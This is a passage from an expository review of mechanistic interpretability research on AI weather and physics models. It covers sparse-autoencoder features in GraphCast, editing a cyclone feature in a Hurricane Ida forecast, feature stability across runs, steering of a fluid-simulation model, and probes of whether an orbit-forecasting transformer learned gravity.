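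Physical models also disagree with each other, so an AI model shouldn't be expected to match one of them perfectly. Running the same sensitivity test on two physical models would show how much disagreement to expect. An AI model would pass if it differed from each of them no more than they differed from each other.

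## GraphCast: finding and altering a tropical cyclone feature

A sensitivity map links a forecast storm to the weather it developed from, but it doesn't show what the network computes in between. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, examined GraphCast's internal values and found a feature that is active in tropical cyclones around the world. Turning the feature up strengthened a forecast hurricane, and turning it down weakened the hurricane. This is good evidence that GraphCast's forecast depends on the feature. Most of the altered storms kept their winds, pressures and temperatures in physical balance, but this is weaker evidence about the feature because the rest of the network might restore the balance after almost any change.

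### From grid to mesh

Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, describe the atmosphere with 227 numbers at each of about a million grid points. These are five surface variables and six others, such as temperature and wind, at each of 37 pressure levels. An encoder condenses the grid onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes, roughly 120 km apart, and stores 512 numbers at each node. Sixteen processing layers then update every node:

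new vᵢ = vᵢ + F(vᵢ, sum of messages from connected nodes)

Here vᵢ is the list of 512 numbers at node i, and F is a small neural network with different weights in each layer. Some connections join neighbouring nodes and others span thousands of kilometres, so information can cross the globe within a few layers. A decoder turns the final values into the predicted change in the weather over the next six hours. MacMillan and Ouellette studied the values after layer 8, halfway through.

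### Rewriting 512 numbers as 32 features

Any one of the 512 numbers may be high in several unrelated situations, such as in a hurricane and over a desert at noon. A network can store far more than 512 patterns this way, provided that each pattern is a particular combination of the numbers and only a few patterns occur at the same place. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those combinations:

α = TopK(W_enc (v − b))

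v̂ = W_dec α + b

The first equation subtracts a constant offset b from the node's values and computes a score for each of 4,096 features. TopK keeps the 32 highest scores, which become the features' activations, and sets the other 4,064 to zero. In the second equation, each feature has a fixed column of 512 numbers in W_dec. The autoencoder multiplies the columns of the 32 active features by their activations, then adds the results and b to get v̂, an approximation of the original values. All the columns have the same norm, so the size of an activation measures how much its feature contributes to the sum.

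Training adjusts both tables of weights to bring v̂ as close as possible to v. MacMillan and Ouellette ran GraphCast for one step from every six-hourly state in 40 years of ERA5 data, which gave 2.39 billion lists of node values. They gave the autoencoder no labels showing which nodes lay inside a storm. An extra term in the training objective revived features that had stopped being active. Allowing more active features at each node would have made the reconstruction more accurate, but there would have been more features to interpret at each node.

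The 4,096 features form a global explanation because the same set applies to every place and date. The 32 activations at one node describe GraphCast's internal state there at one moment.

### Seasons, sea ice and storms

Many of the features follow the time of day or year. One is active in the early morning over dry land, another tracks the tropical rain belt, and a third follows the seasonal heating of deserts. Averaged over the globe, feature activity has peaks at periods of a day and a year, and also at 12 hours and six months. MacMillan and Ouellette explain that a feature for a certain time of day is active again when that time reaches the other side of the planet. These cycles needn't reflect anything GraphCast learned, because an autoencoder trained on an untrained GraphCast also found them.

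Two seasonal features closely follow the extent of sea ice, one in the Arctic and the other in the Antarctic. GraphCast's variables include neither sea ice nor sea-surface temperature, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice, which would be useful because ice insulates cold air from warmer water. But GraphCast does receive the air temperature, location and time of year, and a feature that was simply active in very cold air over polar seas would also follow the ice edge fairly well. MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge that the comparison shows only a correlation. As with the soil-water probes, a stricter test would remove the average seasonal cycle and check whether the feature still identifies years with unusually little ice.

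To look for tropical cyclones, they used a dataset in which people had outlined storms on weather maps. For each feature they fitted a probe that turns its activation at a node into a probability that the node lies in a cyclone. They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged nodes that are in a cyclone) with recall (the share of cyclone nodes that the probe flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

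The best feature, 3243, scored 0.48. It is active in every major cyclone region and followed Hurricane Ida in 2021 and Typhoon Hagibis in 2019 as they moved. The best of the 512 original numbers, or neurons, scored 0.01, which MacMillan and Ouellette call "essentially a randomized predictor".

That description of the neuron is too negative. The data contain about 10,000 nodes outside cyclones for every node inside one, so even a low rate of false alarms makes precision very low. A neuron that flagged 90% of cyclone nodes and only 1.8% of the others would also score 0.01. The probes' training makes this worse because it gives the two groups equal total weight, so each false alarm is penalized only lightly. The autoencoder's feature is clearly much better than any neuron, but the neuron may still carry a good deal of information about cyclones. For atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of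 moist air, the best neuron scored 0.30, better than the best feature of one of the autoencoders.

None of the autoencoders produced a good feature for atmospheric blocking, in which a large, nearly stationary high-pressure system diverts the jet stream for days. The best F1 score was 0.1. GraphCast may not represent blocks as such, because its input is only two states six hours apart, which don't show how long a pattern has lasted. The autoencoders may also have missed them, because they process one node at a time and a block covers many.

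*Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) gives some support to the second explanation. Cheon's autoencoder learns a separate response curve for each feature, so a feature can stay near zero in ordinary weather and rise sharply beyond some threshold. Applied to SONNY, a smaller weather model, it produced a feature that peaked over western Europe during the June 2019 heatwave and closely overlapped the blocking high. The best match from an ordinary autoencoder lay 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. However, Cheon didn't use labelled blocks to find the feature, and a feature for hot weather would have overlapped the same high.

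### Turning the feature up and down in Hurricane Ida

A feature that is active in hurricanes might still play no part in forecasting them, which was the weakness of the river probes. MacMillan and Ouellette tested this by multiplying the activation of feature 3243 by 1 + γ and leaving the other features alone. They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, so that its errors wouldn't disturb the forecast. The edit then reduces to

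new v = v + γαw

where α is the feature's activation at the node and w is its fixed list of 512 numbers. Nothing changes directly at nodes where the feature is inactive. The edit can therefore alter a storm that GraphCast already represents, but it can't place one in a calm sea.

MacMillan and Ouellette started the forecast at noon (UTC) on 28 August 2021, as Ida was intensifying rapidly, and ran it for 40 steps, or ten days. They applied the edit at every step, with γ set to plus or minus 5%, 10% or 50%. The storm's strongest wind rose and its central pressure fell as γ increased. Most of the altered storms roughly followed the original path and died out over land. The exception was the 50% increase, which produced a runaway, unphysical storm. They show only Ida, but report that every cyclone they tested responded similarly.

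Compounding may explain the runaway. If each edit makes the storm 2% stronger, and the feature's activation rises in proportion, then after 40 steps the storm is 1.02⁴⁰ = 2.2 times as strong as it would have been without the edits. Edits with a tenth of that effect would make it only 1.002⁴⁰ = 1.08 times as strong.

The experiment had no control, so it left open whether other edits to the same nodes would have had the same effect. *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) tested two other features from the same autoencoder against controls. One is associated with convection and the other with low-level vorticity, the spin of the air near the surface. Across seven cyclones, returning these features to their storm-free levels reduced the forecast deepening by a median of 2.5 and 3.0 hectopascals, respectively. Doing the same to control features that were active about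 as often worldwide reduced it by less than 0.1 hectopascals.

The controls were weak, however. Inside the storms they were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so rescaling them barely changed GraphCast's internal values. Random changes of the same size would be a fairer control, but Gu and Last ran those only for a group of three convection features, not for the single features compared here.

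Amplifying a feature can also make the forecast more accurate, since GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast cyclones deepen. With the best amplification for each storm, chosen in hindsight, the convection feature cut the error in central pressure by a median of 51%. Gu and Last then chose the amplification for each storm using only the other six:

| Correction | Median error in central pressure (hPa) |
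|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 |
| Average error of the other six storms added to the forecast | 2.3 |

The last correction uses no knowledge of GraphCast's internals and has the lowest median error. If a model makes storms too weak, almost anything that strengthens them will improve the forecast, so an improvement is poor evidence that a feature represents the true mechanism. Gu and Last also measured the errors against ERA5, in which these storms' lowest pressures are more than 40 hPa too high.

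### Three physical checks

MacMillan and Ouellette next checked whether wind, pressure and temperature still fitted together in the altered forecasts.

Hydrostatic balance means that the pressure at any height supports the weight of the air above. It ties the temperature of a layer of air to its thickness:

T = g(Z₂ − Z₁) / (R ln(p₁/p₂))

Z₁ and Z₂ are the heights of the layer's lower and upper pressure levels, p₁ and p₂ are the pressures there, g is gravity and R is the gas constant for dry air. T is the layer's average temperature, with a small correction for moisture. At 260 kelvin, the layer between 550 and 500 hPa is 725 metres thick, and each extra degree thickens it by 2.8 metres. An edit that warmed the core of the hurricane without raising the upper level would break this rule.

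Conservation of mass requires air that flows into a region from the sides to leave through the top or bottom:

∇·v + ∂ω/∂p = 0

The first term is the rate at which the horizontal wind v spreads out. The second is the rate at which the vertical motion ω changes with pressure.

Gradient wind balance applies to air circling a storm. The slope of a pressure surface pulls the air inwards, and this pull has to match the centrifugal and Coriolis effects:

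g × dZ/dr = v²/r + fv

Here r is the distance from the centre, v is now the speed of the circling wind and f depends on latitude. At 28° north and 100 km from the centre, a wind of 40 metres per second requires the surface to slope by 1.9 metres per kilometre. A wind 10% stronger requires a slope 19% steeper, so increasing the wind and the slope by the same percentage would upset the balance.

Hydrostatic balance and mass conservation largely held in the altered forecasts. For moderate edits, the wind that MacMillan and Ouellette calculated from the pressure field also stayed close to the wind that GraphCast predicted.

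AI forecasts can fail such checks. *Imposing the Fundamental Dynamical Constraint of Hydrostatic Balance* (2025) describes a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Irma in which the pressure pattern was too weak for the winds. The paper's hydrostatic constraint made the winds more realistic. GraphCast has no such constraint, so it has evidently learned the balance from data. In *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026), GraphCast's hydrostatic imbalance grew well beyond the normal range during a two-year run.

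But the hydrostatic and mass checks average errors over an area, which can hide a fault in the storm. A storm with a radius of 500 km covers about 0.15% of the Earth, so errors five times as large as normal inside it would raise a global total by less than 2%. Smooth fields may also pass more easily than realistic ones, so a weakened hurricane might pass simply because it is smoother. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) found that GraphCast's hydrostatic imbalance was below the reference level after 12 hours and further below it after ten days, as its forecasts became blurrier. The gradient wind check is the most informative of the three because it tests the storm itself and requires wind and pressure to change by different amounts.

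### A cyclone concept or a network that restores balance

The balance between wind and pressure could come from the feature itself. If so, its 512 numbers encode both a stronger wind and the steeper pressure slope that the wind requires, and GraphCast could be said to have a physical concept of a cyclone. Alternatively, the edit could be physically crude and the rest of the network could correct it. Each edit is followed by eight more layers, the decoder and further forecast steps, all trained to produce weather like ERA5.

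MacMillan and Ouellette raise this possibility and cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023), which found that when researchers disable one attention layer in a language model, another can increase its effect to compensate. Similar compensation in GraphCast would have undone the edit, but Ida's strength still changed in the forecast. GraphCast may instead have kept the stronger wind and adjusted everything else to match.

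Pangu-Weather does something very similar. Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, gave it an impossible starting state, with a 100-metre dip in the 500-hPa surface over the North Pacific and no matching wind. After an hour, air was flowing into the dip at about 5 metres per second. After six hours, the wind had turned nearly parallel to the height contours, as it should, and the dip had shrunk to 58 metres. If GraphCast behaves the same way, an edit that changed only a storm's pressure could also produce a balanced storm one step later. This adjustment is realistic, but it is a property of the whole network rather than of one feature.

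The tendency towards plausible weather can be very strong. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) started a different model from pure random noise and got smooth, coherent forecasts within a few steps, though smooth fields aren't necessarily balanced.

*Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (Beylich, Tempest and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about GraphCast's layers. It turns the model's internal values into weather maps after each layer, using a linear "translator" fitted to convert those values into the form the decoder expects. Patterns larger than about 1,000 km were close to balance from the start. In smaller patterns, the ratio of unbalanced to balanced wind fell by about 30% over the sixteen layers. A hurricane's inner winds are among these smaller patterns, so later layers could well have improved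 the balance of the edited storm.

This doesn't settle the matter, because Beylich and colleagues studied only unedited forecasts. They also fitted the translators to GraphCast's final values, so a translator could itself supply some of the balance. Finally, they measured geostrophic balance, which leaves out the centrifugal term that accounts for 85% of the force in the hurricane example above.

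Applying their method to the edited forecast could settle this. The test would edit feature 3243 and decode the storm straight after layer 8, before the later layers can act. If a 10% stronger wind already comes with a 19% steeper slope, the balance probably comes from the feature. If the match appears only in later layers or after another forecast step, the network is restoring the balance after the edit. The test should also include random edits of the same size at the same nodes, to measure how much balance the translator adds. If those also produce balanced storms, the physical checks don't distinguish feature 3243 from a random edit.

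*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats deletions in language models as interventions that vary in size, some large enough to push a network outside its normal range of internal states. The 50% increase may have pushed GraphCast outside its normal range too, so small edits would make the best test.

Feature 3243 would be only part of GraphCast's representation of a cyclone, even if the result were good. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a cyclone's position, intensity and pressure pattern each relate to several features.

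### Steering simulated fluids

Editing a later layer leaves less of the network after it to counteract the edit. Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025), in *Physics Steering*, edited the last processing block of Walrus, a model trained on simulations of fluids, exploding stars, chemical reactions and other systems. Only the decoder comes after that block, although later forecast steps can still counteract the edit.

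They didn't use an autoencoder. They took simulations of shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other, and sorted them into flows with vortices and smooth flows. The direction for "vortex" is the difference between Walrus's average internal values in the two groups:

Δ = average with vortices − average without

They then added a multiple of Δ to the internal values at each step and rescaled the result to the values' original size. Like a probe, this method works only for a concept that researchers have chosen in advance and can illustrate with examples.

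Subtracting Δ removed vortices from Walrus's forecast. Fear and colleagues point out that the edit may simply have shrunk the changes Walrus predicts from one step to the next, which would leave the smooth starting flow in place. But adding Δ to a smooth flow created vortices, which shrinking the changes could not do. GraphCast also predicts changes, so shrinking them could explain the weakened versions of Ida, but not the strengthened ones.

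Directions for two other properties also worked. Adding the diffusion direction blurred the boundary between fluids, and adding the speed direction made vortices form earlier. The directions also had effects in systems they didn't come from. The speed direction made shock waves in a gas move faster, and the vortex direction turned drifting spots into spirals in a simulated chemical reaction with no fluid flow. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus may have an abstract representation of rotation.

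Simpler explanations remain possible. Shear flow is unstable, so many kinds of disturbance can start a vortex in it, and Fear and colleagues found that flows already close to forming vortices needed only a small push. The chemical system also forms spirals by itself under other settings. Fear and colleagues report no trials with random directions of the same size, which would show whether the vortex direction matters or any push of that size would have the same effect. A general sensitivity to pushes would be less likely to explain why subtracting the direction removes vortices.

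The pressure fields also show that a convincing picture can be physically wrong. When Fear and colleagues kept the spatial layout of Δ, subtracting it inverted the pressure pattern instead of flattening it. A vortex has low pressure at its centre whichever way it spins, so high pressure there represents neither a weaker vortex nor one spinning the opposite way. Most likely, Δ contained the spatial pattern of an average vortex, and subtracting it produced the inverse of that pattern. Averaging Δ over space removed the inversion, but the averaged Δ created smaller and less well-formed vortices.

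Fear and colleagues judge the results mainly by eye and leave open whether the steered flows are physical, but they note that vortices in the gas simulation tended to appear along shock fronts, where one would expect them. The simulations have known equations, so one could measure how badly each steered flow violates them, as MacMillan and Ouellette did for Ida.

### What input attribution could have shown about Ida

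An input attribution for Ida would score each of GraphCast's 471 million input values by its contribution to a single output, such as the storm's central pressure after two days. *GeoXplain* (2026) produces such maps for another weather model, Aurora, and uses a smoothed copy of the input as the baseline for integrated gradients. With that baseline, the method would probably attribute much of a deep hurricane to the sharp low already present at the start. The map could also show which areas of moist air or surrounding wind mattered. Feature 3243's activation doesn't show which measurements produced it.

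*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026) applied layer-wise relevance propagation to the Great Storm of 1987. The highest scores lay along the storm's fronts, which is physically sensible. But this map can't show whether the network processes other storms in the same way internally. A feature that is active in Ida, Hagibis and cyclones in every ocean is evidence that the network processes them at least partly in the same way, while averaging attribution maps over those storms would show only that their forecasts rely on similar surroundings.

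Changing a model's inputs can reveal more than assigning them importance scores. Hakim and Masanam placed low-pressure systems of different strengths in the tropical Atlantic. In Pangu-Weather, lows weaker than about 5 hPa didn't develop, while stronger ones intensified rapidly. A gradient calculated for a 3-hPa low could easily fail to reveal this threshold. When they removed all the moisture from the air, a low that had grown into a hurricane quickly decayed. Scaling feature 3243 couldn't have shown that the forecast storm needs moisture.

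The two approaches would be most useful together. MacMillan and Ouellette worry that a supposed hurricane feature might respond only to strong spin. To test this, one could attribute the activation of feature 3243 to GraphCast's inputs, as Kratzert and colleagues did for the memory cell that tracked snow. The feature is probably a spin detector if only the winds matter, and closer to a hurricane detector if moisture and warm air in the storm's core matter too. Winter storms outside the tropics offer a further check. They can spin strongly but usually have cold cores, so a hurricane feature should stay inactive in them.

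## Whether GraphCast's features reappear when the analysis is repeated

MacMillan and Ouellette found feature 3243 with an autoencoder they had trained once, and Gu and Last ran their cyclone experiments on the same autoencoder. Training starts from random weights, so a second run on the same data can produce a different set of 4,096 features. Liu and colleagues trained 80 autoencoders on GraphCast to see what stays the same. All five runs at layer 8 produced a feature that followed tropical cyclones, but some of these features followed them much better than others.

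### Features of an untrained network and of the mesh

An autoencoder can find features even in an untrained network, as it did when it found daily and seasonal cycles in the untrained GraphCast. MacMillan and Ouellette mapped the twenty most active features from the trained and untrained networks. The trained network's features looked much more like weather patterns, while most of the untrained network's features were active over fixed regions of the globe.

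They made this comparison by eye and give no cyclone score for the untrained network. Wind and pressure readings also reach that network's nodes, so some combination of its 512 numbers might follow cyclones fairly well. Fitting the same cyclone probes to the untrained network's features would show how much of feature 3243's F1 score of 0.48 depends on what GraphCast learned.

Other features reflect the structure of GraphCast's mesh instead of the weather. The mesh starts as a 20-sided solid with 12 corners, and each of six refinements splits every triangle into four. The last refinement adds three-quarters of the 40,962 nodes, and these connect only to their immediate neighbours. Nodes from earlier stages also have long-range connections, so the network may process them differently. The autoencoder is not given these connections and processes all nodes the same way.

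To identify such features, Gu and Last shifted the weather east or west by five different angles and measured whether each feature moved with it:

s = (correlation with the old pattern at the same nodes) − (correlation with the old pattern shifted with the weather)

Six features scored at least 0.5 at every angle. Removing one of them raised the error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500-hPa surface by 1.50 metres, or 19%, on average over six starting dates. Removing a different feature that covered a similar area made almost no difference. Gu and Last conclude that a feature can matter to the forecast without having a physical meaning.

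Setting the feature to zero may exaggerate its importance, though. It is active at the same nodes in all weather, so the later layers have always received roughly the same contribution from it. Removing that contribution could disrupt them even if the feature carries no information about the day's weather. Replacing its activation at each node with that node's average would be a better test. If the error hardly rose, the feature would be acting mostly as a constant input to the later layers. Many of the other mesh features had smaller effects on the forecast.

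### Measuring position, intensity and pressure structure

Liu and colleagues used the same autoencoder design as MacMillan and Ouellette. They trained five autoencoders at each of GraphCast's 16 layers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. They then tested the features on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019, after GraphCast's training data ends. The record contains 2,115 six-hourly time steps with at least one cyclone.

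The position score is also an F1 score, but it is calculated without a probe. A node counts as flagged if the feature is active there, and as part of a cyclone if it lies within the storm's gale-force winds. If the storms cover 20 nodes and the feature is active at 30, of which 15 are inside the storms, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.6. Each feature's overall score is the median of its scores over all time steps.

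For intensity, the team took the deepest pressure anomaly inside the storm, meaning the largest drop below the seasonal average. They compared it with the feature's highest activation in the storm, after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1 over the whole record:

D = rescaled activation − rescaled pressure anomaly

A value near zero means that the two are equally strong on their own scales.

Pressure structure measures how well the feature's activation matches the pattern of pressure within a storm. It is the rank correlation between the activation and the drop in pressure, calculated over nearby nodes that are inside the storm or where the feature is active. It is high if the feature is most active where the pressure is lowest.

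In the run that the team used as its reference, four features at layer 8 had the highest position scores:

| Feature | Position (F1) | Pressure structure (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 613 | 0.512 | 0.644 |
| 1710 | 0.203 | negative |
| 1290 | 0.186 | negative |
| 881 | 0.154 | 0.442 |

Even feature 613 did not track Hurricane Dorian for the storm's full duration. When Dorian was forming in August 2019, the feature was weak and covered only part of the storm. On 1 September, with Dorian near its peak, the feature's position score reached 0.846. The feature weakened again towards the end, before the storm was over.

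### How many features carry each property

To measure how widely a property is spread over the features, Liu and colleagues calculated an effective number:

N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total score. Four features with equal scores give N = 4, and a single feature with all of the score gives N = 1. Over the whole set of features at layer 8, N was 18.5 for position, 59.5 for pressure structure and 703 for intensity. Position therefore seems to belong to a small group of features and intensity to a large part of the set.

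The result for intensity may come largely from the team's scoring method, which gives a feature credit for having a smaller typical error than a feature that is never active. Suppose three storms have rescaled depths of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. An inactive feature misses by those amounts, so its median error is 0.25. A feature whose peak activation is 0.25 in every storm misses by 0.15, 0 and 0.25, so its median error is 0.15. It scores 1 − 0.15/0.25 = 0.4, even though its peak activation is the same in weak and strong storms. Feature 613 can score at most 0.29 on the real storms, because its median D was 0.180 and the inactive feature's median error was 0.252. Many of the 703 features may just have a moderate activation in most storms. Correlating each feature's activation with intensity across storms would better identify the features that track it.

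Low position scores are also hard to interpret. A feature active at 300 rainy tropical nodes, including all 25 nodes inside a cyclone, would score 0.15, about as much as feature 881. It might represent heavy rain rather than cyclones.

Position and pressure structure overlapped in a smaller group, with an effective number of 4.4. Some overlap is inevitable because a cyclone is a region of low pressure, so a feature that is strongest in the storm's core will score well on both measures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the contributions of the storms, GraphCast and the autoencoder. Scoring an ordinary weather variable such as low-level spin the same way would show how much of the overlap comes from the storms alone.

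### Five runs at the same layer

The five autoencoders at layer 8 differed considerably:

| Measure | Range over five runs |
|---|---|
| Position score of the leading feature | 0.345–0.512 |
| Its lead over the next feature | 0.027–0.308 |
| Effective number among the top four, position | 3.08–3.94 |
| Effective number among the top four, intensity | 2.57–3.97 |
| Effective number among the top four, pressure structure | 1.16–2.88 |

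The reference run had the highest position score of the five runs. A team that trained only that autoencoder would have reported one dominant cyclone feature, but with a less favorable seed it would have found two that were almost equally good. In one run, feature 277 was the best for position, but feature 3984, also in the top four, matched the pressure structure better.

Liu and colleagues argue that the features' overall organisation recurs even though the leading features and their ranking change. In every run, several features relate to each property, and some relate to both position and pressure structure. In all 80 autoencoders, the leading feature for position was also more active where pressure was lower. This last result is the firmest, although it was likely because cyclones are low-pressure systems.

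The rest of the organisation is loose enough that few results could have contradicted it. An effective number for four features must lie between 1 and 4, and the values for pressure structure cover more than half of that range. The formula also gives high values when the features' scores are very unequal. In the reference run, feature 613's position score in the first table is two and a half times the next highest, but the effective number is still 3.1.

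Liu and colleagues also chose to compare four features after looking at the reference run. Four was the smallest group that included several features with a positive pressure correlation and some with a negative one. The mixture in that run therefore results from their choice and can't count as a finding. They kept the number at four for the other 79 autoencoders, which makes those a fairer test, but they didn't check whether groups of three or ten would give the same result.

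### What a feature's number means

Feature 1710 ranks second for cyclone position in the reference run, but feature 1710 in MacMillan and Ouellette's autoencoder follows Arctic sea ice. A feature's number is only its position in an arbitrarily ordered list, so two runs whose top-ranked features have different numbers may still have found the same feature. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the features' lists of 512 values across runs, so their results show that the scores and rankings change, but not whether the features themselves do.

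Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, made that comparison for a language model. They trained 96 autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights, and counted two features as the same if their vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in nearly every other run, and about 10% in almost none. Longer training reduced the second group to about 8%. Removing these unstable features affected the language model's predictions much less than removing stable ones.

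Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the network's internal space in every run, but each run divided the region differently, so the features were not just noise. A position on a map can likewise be given as distances north and east or as distances north-east and north-west, and neither is more correct. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 known features lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other 80 nearly always reappeared.

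If GraphCast's cyclone features behave in this way, one run might produce separate features for strong spin and moist air, while a second run produces two different mixtures of them. Turning up "the cyclone feature" would then be a different experiment in each run. Repeating the Hurricane Ida edit with the leading feature from each of Liu and colleagues' five autoencoders at layer 8, using changes of equal size, would test this. If all five strengthened the storm in the same way, the result wouldn't depend on the seed. So far, Liu and colleagues have tested only whether their features match cyclones, not whether GraphCast uses those features.

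Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated their analysis on an untrained language model. Few features were stable across runs, yet automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. A feature that looks meaningful may therefore be an accident of one run, and looking at more maps of it won't reveal this. Nobody has reported the equivalent test for GraphCast. That test would require training several autoencoders on the random-weight version.

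The results also depend on the size of the autoencoder. MacMillan and Ouellette got their best cyclone scores with 2,048 or 4,096 features and lower scores with larger sets. They suggest that a larger autoencoder may split one cyclone feature into several, such as one for Atlantic hurricanes and another for Pacific typhoons. If so, the number of cyclone features found in GraphCast depends partly on a setting the researcher chose. A scientist should treat a numbered feature as one way of describing the network's internal values, not as an object that exists in the network, let alone in the atmosphere.

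### A different kind of autoencoder

Cheon argues that the ordinary autoencoder is too restrictive for weather. Each feature's activation rises in a straight line once it passes a threshold, whereas in Cheon's version, KAN-SAE, it follows a learned curve. On SONNY, 975 of KAN-SAE's 1,024 features were in use, compared with 566 for the ordinary version, and fewer of them duplicated each other. KAN-SAE reconstructed the network's values slightly less well, explaining 84.2% of the variance compared with 86.6%.

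The comparison probably overstates KAN-SAE's advantage. Cheon used a different rule for each autoencoder to decide whether a feature was in use. The ordinary autoencoder also lacked the extra training term that MacMillan and Ouellette used to revive inactive features, and including it might have closed much of the gap.

Cheon found no close match for the heatwave feature in the ordinary version and presents this as evidence that weather features need curves, but reports no repeat runs with other seeds. Liu and colleagues' leading cyclone feature varied by a factor of 1.5 between runs of one design, so a single run of each design can't show whether the curves or the starting weights caused the difference. For Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018, both versions had a feature within 3 degrees of the storm's centre.

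KAN-SAE is also more linear than its paper's title, *Beyond Linear Superposition*, suggests. The curves affect only how active each feature is, and KAN-SAE still rebuilds the network's values as a weighted sum, as an ordinary autoencoder does. When Cheon added increasing amounts of the heatwave feature to SONNY, the forecast temperature over Europe rose almost linearly, by up to 1.42°C on average.

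### From the present storm to the future one

Liu and colleagues' most convincing result is a change across GraphCast's layers. For each autoencoder, they compared the leading position feature's activations with the storm both at the present time and six hours later, the time GraphCast is forecasting. In the first seven layers, the feature's position matched the present storm at least as well as the later one. From layer 8 onwards, it matched the later storm better. The match with pressure structure switched to the later storm at layer 9, while the intensity measure hardly changed.

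GraphCast has to represent the future storm before it produces a forecast, so a shift of this kind had to happen, and the new information is where it happens. The shift is unlikely to be an effect of the scoring, because the team chose each feature for its match with the present storm, which should have favoured the present. The distance involved is small. A tropical cyclone typically moves about 100 km in six hours, slightly less than the spacing between nodes. The crossover comes at about the layer where MacMillan and Ouellette edited Hurricane Ida, so feature 3243 may describe something between the current storm and the forecast one.

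Liu and colleagues report that Mathai and colleagues (2026) found features in GraphCast that follow the intensity of atmospheric rivers and persist through the layers. Liu and colleagues also note that earlier studies of GraphCast's features trained only one autoencoder per layer, so the atmospheric-river features still need to be tested with other seeds.

Beylich and colleagues avoid the problem of autoencoder seeds by not using autoencoders. They use translators to turn the values in each layer into weather maps, and find that the forecast improves with every GraphCast layer. The early layers make broad changes and the later ones add detail. For the height of the 500-hPa surface, the typical wavelength of the changes fell from about 3,000 km at the start to under 600 km in the last layer. Aurora and ArchesWeather, two models with quite different designs, also worked from large scales to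 small. This is stronger evidence than agreement between autoencoders trained on one network, though all three models learned from ERA5.

The translators also show why one can't follow a feature through GraphCast by tracking just one of the 512 numbers. Without translation, the map of that number could change abruptly between layers, even where the underlying information stayed much the same. A fitted translation removed most of these changes.

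However, some of the skill that Beylich and colleagues find in the early values, like some of the balance in the winds, may come from the translators. Skipping all sixteen layers still gave a six-hour forecast whose squared error for most variables was only 30–70% of the error from assuming that the weather stays the same. The team takes this as a sign that GraphCast's encoder has already begun the forecast. But the encoder receives the weather at two times, so the translator could learn to extend the recent trend by itself. Fitting the same kind of translator to an untrained encoder would show how much the translator can do alone.

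## Planetary orbits: whether an accurate forecaster has learned gravity

Newton's law of gravity is enough to forecast a planet's orbit around a star, whereas nobody could write down everything GraphCast needs to represent to forecast a cyclone. This makes it easier to ask whether an accurate forecaster of orbits has learned the physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated orbits and concluded that it hadn't learned gravity, because it couldn't apply Newton's law to new tasks. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the failure to how the problem had been set up, and found that a transformer with a very short memory does encode the force. The first test can't show how the original network made its forecasts. The second shows that the force can be read from the network, but not that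 the forecasts depend on it.

### Forecasting ten million solar systems

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force:

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict positions would infer the law from the ellipses.

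They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and recorded the planets' positions either every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the Earth's distance from the Sun), into 7,000 bins. The transformer learned to predict the next bin, much as a language model learns to predict the next word.

The transformer's forecasts had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move so little between readings that repeating the last position would give an R² above 0.998, so the longer forecasts are better evidence of skill. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last position.

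### The inductive bias probe

A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns over others when the data fit more than one. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics would generalise from a few measurements of an orbit by using its state, which consists of six numbers: two for the planet's position relative to the star, two for its relative velocity, and the two masses. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the transformer generalises the same way.

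The researchers first invented a quantity by adding up the six numbers with random weights. They then fine-tuned a copy of the transformer on the quantity's value at one moment in each of 100 orbits. They did this for 100 invented quantities, and each of the 100 fine-tuned copies made predictions for the same held-out orbits.

The probe doesn't score these predictions for accuracy, because 100 examples leave room for many reasonable extrapolations. It measures how closely the predictions for two inputs agree across all the copies:

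I(xᵢ, xⱼ) = −average over the copies of [m(xᵢ) − m(xⱼ)]²

Here m(xᵢ) is a copy's prediction for input xᵢ. The team computed the same score for an oracle, a simple model that learned the same invented quantities but received the true state. Suppose planets A and B have nearly the same state and planet C has a very different one. For two invented quantities, the oracle predicts 1.0 and −0.5 for A, 1.1 and −0.5 for B, and −2.0 and 1.0 for C. The average squared gap is 0.005 between A and B, and 5.6 between A and C. If the transformer generalises from the state, its copies should also predict similar values for A and B and very different values for A and C.

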